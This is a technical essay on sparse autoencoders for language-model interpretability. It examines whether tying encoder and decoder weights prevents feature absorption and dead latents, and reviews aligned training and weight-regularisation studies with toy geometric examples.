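The two Gemma models show little of the problem, since their most important latents already recur more often than the rest. The problem also varies with depth. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and top-50 sharing is 96% without any remedy. But a large PC1 share doesn't determine the outcome alone. Llama-3.1-8B has about the same PC1 share as GPT-2 but much higher top-50 sharing, probably because its tiles matter almost only on the first token.

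Even where the bypass works best, it repairs only the top of the ranking. Across the nine models in the bypass table, the share of all live latents that recur stays between 44% and 68%, and in three models it falls by more than two percentage points. Accuracy in sparse probing with 20 latents changes by less than one percentage point on average, in either direction. We would expect this if tiles are only about 1% of live latents. The other latents that fail to recur hardly align with PC1, so removing PC1 should not make them more likely to recur. By contrast, the L1 penalty with ReLU raised sharing across the whole dictionary to between 69% and 85%.

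## Does tying the decoder to the encoder keep features apart?

Each latent has an encoder vector that detects a feature and a decoder vector that writes it to the output. Removing PC1 or normalising the inputs does not change this. Full weight tying makes the two vectors the same throughout training, while tied initialisation makes them the same only at the start.

Cunningham and colleagues gave three reasons for tying the weights of their SAEs. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that defines it, or very similar. Tying also halves the memory needed for the weights, so an SAE with 4,096 latents on 512-dimensional activations needs 2.1 million weights instead of 4.2 million. The third reason was that each latent then has only one direction to interpret. They saw no drop in performance on the residual stream and some drop on neuron activations,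 but gave no figures for either.

The comments on *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), a post from the same team, add the argument that subtracting a tied latent's contribution from the input switches the latent off. Suppose a tied latent with a unit vector v and no bias fires at 5. If we subtract 5v from the input and run the SAE again, the latent's dot product falls to zero. With separate encoder and decoder vectors w and d, subtracting 5d leaves 5(1 − w·d), which is zero only if w·d = 1. This is a weak reason to tie, because the frequent latents in Anthropic's untied SAE already had a w·d close to 1.

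### What a single vector rules out

In a tied SAE with unit vectors, exact duplicates increase the reconstruction error whenever a feature's strength varies. In the plane example, an untied SAE could hold two copies of the latent for g₂ at no extra loss by halving both encoder vectors. The tied SAE can't halve them, so when g₂ is on at strength 2, both copies fire at 2 and the output is twice as long as it should be. Encoder biases of −1 would correct the length at this strength, but a feature of strength 3 would then come out at strength 4.

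Tying also prevents latents from sharing a decoder direction while firing on separate sets of inputs. If two tied latents have the same decoder vector, they also have the same encoder vector, so only their thresholds can differ.

Several tied latents can still rebuild one signal together. For example, if two latents have unit vectors at 45 degrees to either side of g₁, and g₁ is on at strength 2, each latent fires at 1.41 and their outputs add up to exactly (2, 0). As with the earlier pair at 60 degrees, an L1 penalty discourages this but TopK doesn't.

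The two vectors in this solution are perpendicular to each other, and Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, explain why tying favours such pairs. Let D contain the unit vectors of the latents active on an input x, and let z be their activations. If z is the best possible code for those latents, the remaining error r = x − Dz is perpendicular to every column of D. A tied encoder without biases computes

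z = Dᵀx = Dᵀ(Dz + r) = DᵀDz

For two active latents whose vectors have cosine ρ, the first line of this equation is z₁ = z₁ + ρz₂. Since z₂ is positive, ρ must be zero.

The same holds for larger groups, provided their activations vary enough from input to input. But the argument applies only to latents that fire together, because latents that never do can overlap without affecting each other's activations. Costa and Tolooshams also show that an encoder bias, a free encoder length or a separate encoder direction can weaken the pressure to keep latents apart. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, SAEs with tight constraints had less overlap among latents that fire together than SAEs with looser constraints.

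So tying does push latents apart. If the language model's own features are not perpendicular, though, it can push them too far.

### When the best detector is not the feature

Let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.5, 0.87) be two features 60 degrees apart, which can be on separately or together, with varying strengths. If a tied SAE uses these vectors for its latents and only g₁ is on, at strength 1, the input's dot products with the two vectors are 1 and 0.5. The second latent fires although its feature is absent, and the output is g₁ + 0.5g₂. When both features are on at strength 1, both latents fire at 1.5 and the output is 50% too long.

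An untied SAE can keep g₁ and g₂ as decoder vectors and use these encoder vectors:

w₁ = (1, −0.58)

w₂ = (0, 1.15)

Each encoder direction has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and is perpendicular to the other's, so each latent measures the strength of its own feature exactly, regardless of the other's strength. Since w₁ = 1.33g₁ − 0.67g₂, the encoder measures the first feature and subtracts what the second would contribute. Aidan Ewart, one of Cunningham's co-authors, defended untied weights on these grounds in the comments on the 2023 post. He suggested that such a subtraction could remove noise when two features never occur together but their directions overlap.

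A tied SAE can reconstruct the same data exactly with the wrong directions. It can use two perpendicular vectors, at −15 and 75 degrees, each 15 degrees away from the feature it resembles. When only g₁ is on, the latents fire at 0.97 and 0.26, so the second latent responds weakly to a feature it isn't supposed to represent.

Nanda distinguishes a feature's representation direction, which the feature adds to the activations, from its detection direction, which we should project onto to recover the feature's strength. The two coincide if all representation directions are perpendicular, but this is impossible in superposition.

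Bricken and colleagues saw signs of this separation in their SAE. Three of its latents each respond to a different kind of base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. Their decoder vectors are similar, perhaps because the features lead the language model to predict many of the same next tokens. Their encoder vectors are also related but less similar to one another, which helps the SAE distinguish the three kinds. Bricken and colleagues regard the encoder as a fast approximation to a multi-step sparse coding algorithm, and argue that separate weights give it more capacity.

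In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, excluding the rare latents that shared one encoder direction. The distribution seemed to have two peaks, a large one near 0.5 and another near 0.75. He took this as evidence that the two vectors do different jobs and that researchers shouldn't tie them.

A cosine of 0.5 means a tilt of 60 degrees, twice the tilt in the two-feature example. If a detector avoids a whole group of other features, its cosine with its own feature is the length of the part of that feature perpendicular to the group. At a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of the feature's squared length would lie in directions the detector avoids. Keeping w·d at 1 would require an encoder vector of length 2, which would double the latent's response to random noise. The tilt helps only if it removes more interference than the noise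 it adds.

A reader of Nanda's post found that the frequent latents overlapped more than random directions would. The variance of the cosines between their decoder vectors was 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random vectors. A typical cosine was therefore about 0.045, roughly twice as large as expected. These overlaps are small, but thousands of them can matter together.

Nanda and Bricken et al. both studied neuron activations, the same setting in which Cunningham et al. saw tying reduce performance. These results therefore provide little evidence about the residual stream. Even on neurons, the tied SAEs may also have been handicapped by their lack of an output bias. Without one, their latents had to reconstruct the average activation, which is far from zero when most neurons have positive outputs.

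### How "starts with S" misses "short"

Separate encoder vectors can also create a problem that a detector for overlapping features would not have. Let p be a feature for "starts with S" and c a feature for the word "short". The two features are perpendicular and have strength 1 when on. Feature c occurs only with p, because "short" starts with S. The input is p + c on "short" and p on other words that start with S.

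A clear solution would give p and c one latent each. Both would then fire on "short". But an untied SAE can use fewer active latents:

- The first latent has the encoder vector p − c and the decoder vector p.
- The second has the encoder vector c and the decoder vector p + c.

For input p, the dot products are 1 and 0, and the output is p. For input p + c, they are 0 and 1, and the output is p + c. Both reconstructions are exact, and each uses one active latent. But the latent that appears to mean "starts with S" does not activate on "short", because the output of the latent for "short" now includes the information that the word starts with S.

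*A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and proves that it lowers the loss of an SAE with a sparsity penalty. With unit-length decoder vectors, the second latent fires at 1.41 on "short", whereas the two latents of the clear solution have a total activation of 2. The L1 penalty is therefore 0.59λ lower on every such token, and reconstruction is no worse.

The paper's real example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 classifies words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier found for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that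 direction.

The researchers then tested whether the language model uses this small component. They gave the model a spelling task and switched latents off one at a time. For the word "short", switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's decoder vector before switching it off, the effect almost disappeared. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

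### Why tying blocks the trick, and when it doesn't

A tied SAE can't give the first latent the encoder vector p − c and the decoder vector p. If it uses p − c for both, the latent stays off for "short" but adds an unwanted −c to the reconstruction of all other words starting with S. If it uses p for both, the dot product is 1 for "short" and the other words alike, so no threshold can switch the latent off for "short" alone.

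The table compares three pairs of latents, all with unit-length decoder vectors and no biases. In the tied version of absorption, the vectors are p and (p + c)/√2.

| Input | Clear solution | Absorption, untied | Absorption, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (other S words) | Fires at 1 and 0; exact | Fires at 1 and 0; exact | Fires at 1 and 0.71; output 1.5p + 0.5c |
| p + c ("short") | Fires at 1 and 1; exact | Fires at 0 and 1.41; exact | Fires at 1 and 1.41; output 2p + c |

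This argument relies on each latent firing according to its own pre-activation alone, as under ReLU or JumpReLU. Under TopK, only the k latents with the largest pre-activations fire, and absorption becomes possible even with tied weights. With the vectors in the last column and k = 1, the first latent fires on p because its pre-activation is larger (1 against 0.71), and the output is p. On "short", the second latent fires (1.41 against 1), and the output is p + c. Both reconstructions are exact, while the clear solution has to leave out either p or c on "short".

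The pressure towards perpendicular vectors doesn't prevent this either, because these two latents never fire together. With k = 2, the clear solution is exact and the tied version of absorption is not. Tying therefore protects against absorption under TopK only if k is large enough for the general latents to fire too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many public SAEs may have too low an L0, which suggests that this condition often fails.

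### Tied weights in toy models

The toy experiments in *A is for Absorption* used SAEs with ReLU, an L1 penalty and four latents. The data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was on for 25% of inputs and each of the others for 5%. When the features were independent, an untied SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for this pair and still recovered the two independent features.

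Absorption was less complete when the first feature's strength varied. The absorbing latent writes p and c in a fixed ratio, so when the first feature was strong, the general latent fired weakly to supply the extra p. Absorption was also weaker when the second feature sometimes occurred without the first, but raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 made it stronger again.

Some of the same researchers then tied the weights and trained on the original pair again. The SAE recovered all four features without absorption. It also recovered ten features in nine dimensions without absorption, with cosines of about 0.1 in magnitude between feature directions. The reconstruction error in this second test was no longer zero, as we would expect if a tied encoder can't subtract the overlap between features.

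In later tests, tying also changed what happened to spare latents. With four independent features and eight latents, an untied SAE learned the four features, a duplicate of one of them and a latent for two features occurring together, while the other two latents died. As in absorption, the combined latent reduces the L1 penalty, because one latent firing at 1.41 is penalised less than two firing at 1. The tied SAE learned each feature once and let the other four latents die. Its solution was better, even though half of its latents were dead, compared with a quarter in the untied SAE. When there are more latents than features, a higher share of dead latents can mean less duplication and mixing.

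The tied SAE still recovered the right features when the researchers added absorption-prone pairs to this oversized dictionary. But an SAE for a language model is unlikely to have more latents than the model has features.

### Why tied autoencoders on Gemma still mixed features

Tying worked on the first toy data, where the SAE had as many latents as features. But when the researchers trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they still found problematic latents. They reported no score for how common these were, and weren't sure whether to call the problem absorption. To explain it, they returned to toy data and varied the number of latents. Having more latents than features didn't harm a tied SAE, but having fewer did.

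The experiment used 20 perpendicular features and five latents. An SAE that can represent only some features should represent those whose omission would cause the largest squared error, which depends on how often a feature occurs and on the square of its strength. With independent features, both tied and untied SAEs cleanly represented each of the expected five, numbered 4 to 8.

They then made feature 12 occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. Feature 12 was too weak to get its own latent. The tied latents for features 5 and 7 each learned part of it, because this improved reconstruction of the inputs on which they fired. The same incentive makes narrow SAEs merge correlated features.

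Each of these latents also contained a small negative piece of the other's main feature. The researchers suggest that this corrects the output when features 5 and 7 are both on, since the two latents would otherwise write too much of feature 12. The negative pieces also make the latents perpendicular. Suppose that, before scaling to unit length, their vectors are

v₅ = g₅ + αg₁₂ − βg₇

v₇ = g₇ + αg₁₂ − βg₅

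The dot product of the two latents is α² − 2β, which is zero when β = α²/2. If each latent contains 0.4 of feature 12, a negative component of 0.08 makes them perpendicular. The latents in the experiment were already perpendicular, so an additional penalty on overlapping latents would not remove the mixture.

The mixing was worse when the shared feature was strong enough to warrant its own latent. When feature 6 fired alongside features 5 and 7, the SAE used only two latents for combinations of the three and used the spare latent for feature 3. In the extreme case, an SAE with a single latent learned almost the same mixture of a general feature and its special cases with or without tying.

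### Penalising weak activations

The researchers noticed that the mixed latents fired at several levels. The latent for feature 7 fired strongly when feature 7 was on, but weakly when only feature 12 was on, because its vector contained a piece of feature 12. The vector also contained a negative piece of feature 5, which split each of these levels in two, so a histogram of the latent's activations had four peaks. Histograms for the clean latents had only one peak.

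They therefore set a threshold τⱼ between the weak and strong activations of each latent j and added a penalty for inputs below it. For a batch of B inputs and K latents, the penalty is

(λ/BK) × the sum of cos(xᵢ − b, vⱼ)² over all pairs where latent j fires at or below τⱼ on input i

where b is the output bias and vⱼ is the latent's vector. The penalty pushes each vector to be perpendicular to inputs on which its main feature is probably absent. For feature 7's latent, those include inputs with feature 12 alone, so the piece of feature 12 disappears. The latent then no longer needs a negative piece of feature 5 to correct for it.

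This exactly recovered all five features when the shared feature was the weak one. When the shared feature was feature 6, the SAE learned clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 but none for feature 6, even though leaving that one out caused the largest error. The researchers think the penalty made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move to feature 6. In this case the remedy removed the mixed latents but left a feature missing, even though the data was designed to have clear activation levels.

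The method had not worked well on a real language model. Activation peaks in such a model may overlap, so that no threshold separates them. A latent's strongest activations may not correspond to its main feature. A single real feature could also fire at several levels, for example if a weak activation represents uncertainty.

### What a cosine of 0.5 can tell us

In the discussion of the toy results, one of the researchers replied to the earlier argument against tying that a difference between the encoder and decoder doesn't show that untied weights find better features, because absorption also makes them differ. In the example with "short", the cosine similarity between encoder and decoder is 0.71 for both latents.

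The geometry supports this reply. The absorbing decoder vectors, p and p + c, are 45 degrees apart, while the encoder vectors, p − c and c, are 135 degrees apart. Each encoder vector is also perpendicular to the other latent's decoder vector, as with the two features at 60 degrees. In both cases, the decoder vectors are similar and the encoder vectors tilt away from each other, the pattern Bricken and colleagues describe for base64. We can't tell from the weights alone whether the true features are p and p + c or p and c. In the first case the encoder is an excellent detector, and in the second it has absorbed one feature into the other.

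Absorption can produce Nanda's median when there are more special cases. If a general latent must not fire when any of three perpendicular features as strong as its own is present, its encoder vector is p − c₁ − c₂ − c₃, which has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with p.

But the measured case of absorption is much milder. If the "starts with S" component, with its cosine of 0.12, were the only difference between the encoder and decoder directions of latent 1085, their cosine would still be 0.99. The decoder would need about 50 such components, all perpendicular, to bring it down to 0.5. This isn't impossible, since a word has many general properties, but one absorbed feature of realistic size can't account for such a large tilt.

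Besides better detection and absorption, a hidden bias could explain why encoder and decoder directions differ. Anthropic found that ordinary latents, like the dying ones, had encoder weights on weakly active neurons, where they can act as such a bias. The decoder doesn't need to copy these weights. If they made up three quarters of an encoder vector's squared length and the rest of the vector matched the decoder direction, the cosine would again be 0.5. Nanda's median is therefore good evidence that untied SAEs learn different encoder and decoder directions, but not that this helps them detect features better.

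Readers suggested running each latent's encoder and decoder directions separately over text and comparing the inputs that score highest. In the absorption example, the decoder direction p scores 1 on "short" and the encoder direction scores 0, so the comparison would expose the missing case. But in the 60-degree example, the decoder direction for g₁ scores 0.5 on g₂ alone, while the encoder direction correctly scores 0. Comparing the two directions can therefore identify cases to check, but we still need to know whether the feature is present in each one. Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check that "short" starts with S.

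### The cost in sparsity

Another reader called untied weights a strange hack but warned that tying them makes SAEs much less sparse on real data. He also considered the latents of untied SAEs mostly interpretable and useful. He gave no figures, and the size of the loss in sparsity remains unclear, but some loss makes sense. In the example with "short", avoiding absorption takes two active latents instead of one. If the language model represents ten general properties of a word, avoiding absorption may need ten active latents in addition to the one for the word itself.

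One of the researchers who ran the toy experiments replied that such sparsity is not worth having if it comes from absorption. A language model probably represents some very common properties, such as being a noun, and their latents ought to fire often. If he is right, comparing tied and untied SAEs at the same L0 puts the tied one at a disadvantage, since it has to use active latents for properties that the untied one has absorbed into latents for specific words. But a tied SAE may also need extra active latents for a bad reason, as when two perpendicular vectors rebuild one of the features in the 60-degree example. We can't tell from a higher L0 alone which has happened.

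### The missing comparison

A search found no recent study that trained otherwise identical tied and untied SAEs on a language model and scored both for interpretability. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* compares two early projects, which differed in much more than tying. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of models with 6 and 24 layers, using about 10 million tokens, and did not revive dead latents. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the neurons of a one-layer model, using 8 billion tokens, and did revive them. The two teams also used different language models to score their latents. The post gives no scores that would isolate the effect of tying, and its writer thought the interpretability measures of the time were too coarse to settle the question.

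The closest recent test is in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Its tied SAEs restrict each latent to a fixed random subset of the activation's coordinates. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents and 64 active per token, an SAE with 200 of 512 coordinates per latent compares with an ordinary untied SAE as follows:

| Measure | Tied, restricted | Untied, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence rating (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 3.59 |
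| Relative reconstruction error | 0.415 | 0.342 |
| Predictive performance preserved | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Dead latents | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Two language models rated the latents for coherence without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated only 25 latents per SAE, and each average has a standard error of 0.19. The difference of 0.13 is about half its standard error, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of half a point in either direction. The restriction is also a serious confounder, since the rating fell to 2.83 when each latent had only seven coordinates. The study included a tied SAE without the restriction, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but the judges did not rate its latents.

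Even a larger version of this test might not detect the improvement that tying is supposed to bring. The judges saw the 15 texts on which each latent fired most strongly and rated how well they fitted a single theme. A latent for words starting with S could get full marks on those texts even if it failed to fire on "short". To detect such failures, researchers would have to test both SAEs on words where the latent should fire, as *A is for Absorption* did for spelling.

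## Is it enough to start with tied weights, or to pull them towards each other?

Full tying forces each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be the same, but the encoder may need different vectors to distinguish overlapping features. Most researchers now tie the vectors only at the start of training. Two methods from 2026 also influence them during training. Aligned training fixes the inner product of each pair, and weight regularisation penalises large weights.

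### Why the first updates matter

Suppose a latent's encoder vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the input is (2, 0), so the latent fires at 1.6. If it did not fire, the squared error would be 4.

If the weights start tied, the decoder vector is also (0.8, 0.6) at first. The latent's output is then (1.28, 0.96), which lowers the squared error to 1.44. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 turns the decoder vector towards the input and leaves the encoder vector unchanged.

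Now suppose the decoder vector starts at (−0.6, −0.8), chosen independently of the encoder. The latent writes (−0.96, −1.28), which raises the squared error to 10.4. Making the latent fire less reduces this error fastest, so the same step moves the encoder vector to (−0.32, 0.6). The decoder vector also turns partly towards the input, but the encoder vector's dot product with that input is now −0.64, so the latent no longer fires on it and the decoder's change doesn't improve its reconstruction.

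If a latent's encoder and decoder share the same unit vector, and it fires alone at strength f, it lowers the squared error by f². If its decoder is instead an independent random unit vector, it raises the error by f² on average. Starting with tied weights therefore makes a latent useful the first time it fires, but doesn't help a latent that never fires, for example because a large constant offset keeps its pre-activation below zero.

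The argument also requires the SAE to reconstruct its own input. If an SAE reads one layer and predicts another, a direction may not mean the same thing in both, so Anthropic's January 2025 recipe starts with tied weights only when the input and the target are the same.

Tied weights can still be a poor starting point when there are many latents. With random unit vectors, zero biases and ReLU, about half of the m latents fire on any input. In n dimensions, their outputs add up to about m/(2n) times the input, so with 32 latents per dimension, the output is about 16 times as long as the input. This may be why Anthropic found in April 2024 that the initial reconstruction loss grew with the number of latents. The 2025 recipe counteracts this growth by multiplying the initial encoder weights by n/m.

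### Training dead latents on the remaining error

Gao and colleagues combined the tied start with an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction x̂ and its error, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the latents that have not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million, take those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
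3. Use these latents' activations and decoder vectors to form an estimate ê of the error.
4. Add α‖e − ê‖² to the loss, typically with α = 1/32.

The extra loss adds about 10% to the computation needed for training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) treats the error e as a fixed target, so gradients from this loss reach only the chosen dead latents and the pre-encoder bias.

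In the three-step example of latent death, AuxK would give latent 3 a gradient when g₁ is on, because the latent's dot product is then 1.2. But AuxK gives it no gradient when g₃ is on, because the dot product is then −1.98, and g₃ is the feature the SAE is missing. AuxK can only help the latent learn g₃ indirectly, by first changing it with gradients from other inputs.

Gao and colleagues tested the two measures on SAEs with about 2 million latents, trained on GPT-2 with k = 32. With either measure or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the reduction to the combination. In a separate test with about 131,000 latents, the tied start also substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which used both measures and had 16 million latents.

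The share of dead latents can be low without AuxK. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left few latents dead with tied initial weights and no method of reviving latents, though its other changes may also have helped. The 2025 recipe adds a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which pushes them towards their thresholds. Unlike AuxK, this penalty doesn't depend on whether a latent would help to reconstruct anything.

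AuxK can also fail to keep latents in regular use. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found more dead latents when L0 was as low as 15, despite an auxiliary loss. Those latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive. The researchers take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

### How far the vectors drift apart

Starting with tied weights soon became common. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, used it for every type of SAE it trained. *SPARC* (2025), which trains SAEs with latents shared between models, combines it with a unit-norm decoder, AuxK and periodic resets of inactive latents. Because such recipes combine several measures, a low share of dead latents in any one of them is only weak evidence that the tied start helps.

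Trained SAEs usually have encoder and decoder vectors that are related but clearly different. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama Scope. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports angles of 24 to 50 degrees (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64) and describes the mismatch as natural and necessary. But absorption or a hidden bias could also produce such angles.

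But the starting directions may matter throughout training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the loss levels off early, while the decoder vectors are still close to their random starting directions. If an SAE starts with tied weights and its decoder vectors hardly move, most of the later separation between encoder and decoder weights must come from changes in the encoder.

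### Fixing the inner product, not the angle

Brzozowski and Chung propose a constraint that lasts throughout training. For each latent, they define the alignment score

a = w·d

where w is the encoder vector and d the decoder vector. If we feed the latent an input s·d and ignore the biases, it fires at s·a and writes s·a·d. With a = 1, it returns exactly what it received. With a = 0.5, it returns half, and with a = 0, it doesn't respond to its own decoder direction at all.

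The score, the inner product of w and d, doesn't change if we multiply the decoder vector d by a positive number and divide the encoder vector w by the same number. The loss doesn't change either if we use Brzozowski and Chung's length-weighted L1 penalty. Cosine similarity is also unchanged by this rescaling. But doubling only w doubles both the latent's output and the score, while cosine similarity stays the same.

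Public SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B have two groups of latents, one with scores near 1 and one with scores near 0. For an SAE on Pythia's neurons, the score correlated at 0.65 with how closely each latent matched a latent in a larger SAE. It correlated at only 0.32 with automated interpretability, so it accounted for about 10% of the variation in interpretability.

Aligned training makes every score equal to 1. The optimiser trains an unconstrained vector A for each latent, and the SAE computes the encoder vector from it:

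w = A + αd, with α = (1 − A·d) / ‖d‖²

For example, let A = (0.8, 0.6) and d = (−0.6, −0.8), the mismatched pair from the start of this section. Their inner product is −0.96, so α is 1.96 and w becomes (−0.38, −0.97). Now w·d = 1, so the latent responds to the direction it writes. Ordinary gradient descent still trains A, d and the biases, and the constraint adds no setting to tune.

This constraint is much weaker than tying. The encoder vector can have any component perpendicular to the unit decoder vector, so an encoder vector of length 2 can have a score of 1 and a cosine of only 0.5. The accurate detectors for two features 60 degrees apart, w₁ = (1, −0.58) and w₂ = (0, 1.15), both satisfy the constraint, so aligned training allows the encoder to correct for overlap. It also allows absorption, because both absorbing latents from the "short" example satisfy the constraint too.

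### What aligned training improved

Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They compared each aligned SAE with a standard one at the same sparsity.

In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead with standard training and almost none with aligned training. The result held for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and in a run with 500 million tokens. The aligned SAEs needed no resampling or auxiliary loss. Reconstruction generally improved, although for TopK and BatchTopK the improvement was in SAEs with many active latents.

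Brzozowski and Chung say that the constraint eliminates dead latents structurally. It removes one cause of dead latents, because training can no longer shrink the whole encoder vector to zero or turn it away from the decoder vector. But the encoder bias remains free, and a sufficiently negative bias can silence any latent. The constraint also doesn't help a latent that TopK doesn't select. In the three-step example, every latent started with an inner product of 1, and latent 3 still received no gradient. The constraint therefore doesn't guarantee the low share of dead latents found in the experiments.

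The evidence on feature quality is more limited. In SAEBench's test of removing a misleading association, aligned SAEs did better on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs were slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs were better above that, by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective, but on Gemma it helped more at higher L0, where the SAE is less selective.

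They also didn't measure automated interpretability for the aligned SAEs. The correlation of 0.32 comes from standard SAEs, where a low score may indicate a poor latent. Forcing the score to 1 doesn't necessarily improve the latent, and it means the score can no longer help identify poor ones.

To measure stability, they matched each decoder vector with its nearest neighbour in an SAE trained with another seed. For TopK SAEs on Gemma with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, aligned runs agreed more closely across seeds than standard runs did throughout training. They take the early appearance of this gap as evidence that it wasn't merely an artefact of initialisation, but the evidence is weak because better initialisation would also have an early effect.

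Agreement at the end of training can also be misleading when runs share a starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows this for archetypal SAEs, whose decoder vectors must be weighted averages of data points. In the original tests, every run began with the same decoder, so the distance between runs was zero before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random decoders, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour (one minus the cosine) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

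### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook pull the vectors together less directly. They add one of two penalties to the loss. The L2 penalty is

λ_w(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights. The L1 penalty uses absolute values instead. It differs from the usual L1 penalty in SAEs, which applies to activations.

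We can see why L2 might align a latent from the inequality

‖w‖² + ‖d‖² ≥ 2‖w‖‖d‖ ≥ 2w·d

The two sides are equal only when w and d are the same vector. So among latents with a given alignment score, the L2 penalty is lowest for tied ones.

With a unit-norm decoder, each of the m decoder vectors contributes 1 to ‖W_dec‖², so the penalty becomes λ_w(‖W_enc‖² + m). Only changes to the encoder can lower it, since m is constant. The penalty still favours alignment, because the shortest encoder vector with w·d = 1 is d itself. But it discourages useful tilts as well as harmful ones, since the accurate detector (1, −0.58) has a squared length of 1.33 instead of 1, and the absorbing encoder vector p − c has a squared length of 2.

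An L1 weight penalty still affects a unit-norm decoder. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 1 and about 1.4, so the penalty favours decoder vectors with a few large entries and the rest near zero.

Jedryszek and Crook first trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They found the best one-to-one matching of latents between two runs, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors, ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity. They called a latent shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each. For the "matched decoder" column in this table, only the decoder vectors had to be similar.

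| Start and decoder | Weight penalty | Matched decoder | Shared, all latents | Shared, "alive" latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, free lengths | None | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untied, free lengths | L1 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Untied, free lengths | L2 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Tied start, unit norm | None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Tied start, unit norm | L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tied start, unit norm | L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

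Combining tied initial weights with a unit-norm decoder made decoder vectors far more reproducible, but few latents met the stricter test until the experimenters added a weight penalty. They always changed the initial weights and the decoder constraint together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

The paper highlights the 22.5% for L2, the highest percentage of alive latents that are shared. Counting all latents, L1 did slightly better, with about 221 shared latents compared with 197 for L2.

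### When "alive" means "aligned"

The difference comes from how Jedryszek and Crook define "alive". They count a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, whether or not it fires.

This rule can count a latent that never fires as alive. If the latent starts tied, it gets no gradient without AuxK or a weight penalty, so its cosine stays at 1. The rule can also exclude latents that recur. In the untied L2 runs, 4.9% of the 1,568 latents were shared, or about 77. Only 2.9% of alive latents were shared, so at most 45 of the 77 counted as alive and the rule excluded at least 32. Some of those may have been useless latents that drifted to the same direction, like the rare cluster in Nanda's SAE, but the rule doesn't distinguish them from useful ones.

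The threshold is lenient for a latent that reconstructs its own direction at full strength. If w·d = 1 and the decoder vector has length 1, the cosine falls below 0.1 only when the encoder vector is more than 10 times as long. Jedryszek and Crook also report that most cosines are far from the threshold, so moving it slightly would make little difference.

The larger problem is that the rule makes the penalty look more effective than it is on a language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, all with a tied start and a unit-norm decoder. An L2 penalty with λ_w = 10⁻⁴ raised the share of alive latents that recurred from less than 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, all 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty and only 1,699 with it. The number of recurring latents therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, or from less than 2% to about 3.6% of all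 latents.

L2 increased the number of shared latents, so it did more than remove the ones that don't recur. But most of the apparent improvement in the share comes from dividing by fewer latents. The rule favours the regularised SAE because it removes about 90% of that SAE's latents before computing the share, and none of the other's.

The definition of "shared" also favours aligned SAEs. If encoder and decoder vectors are nearly identical, a match between two decoders almost guarantees a match between the encoders, whereas in an untied SAE these are two separate tests. Comparing latents by which inputs activate them would avoid this advantage.

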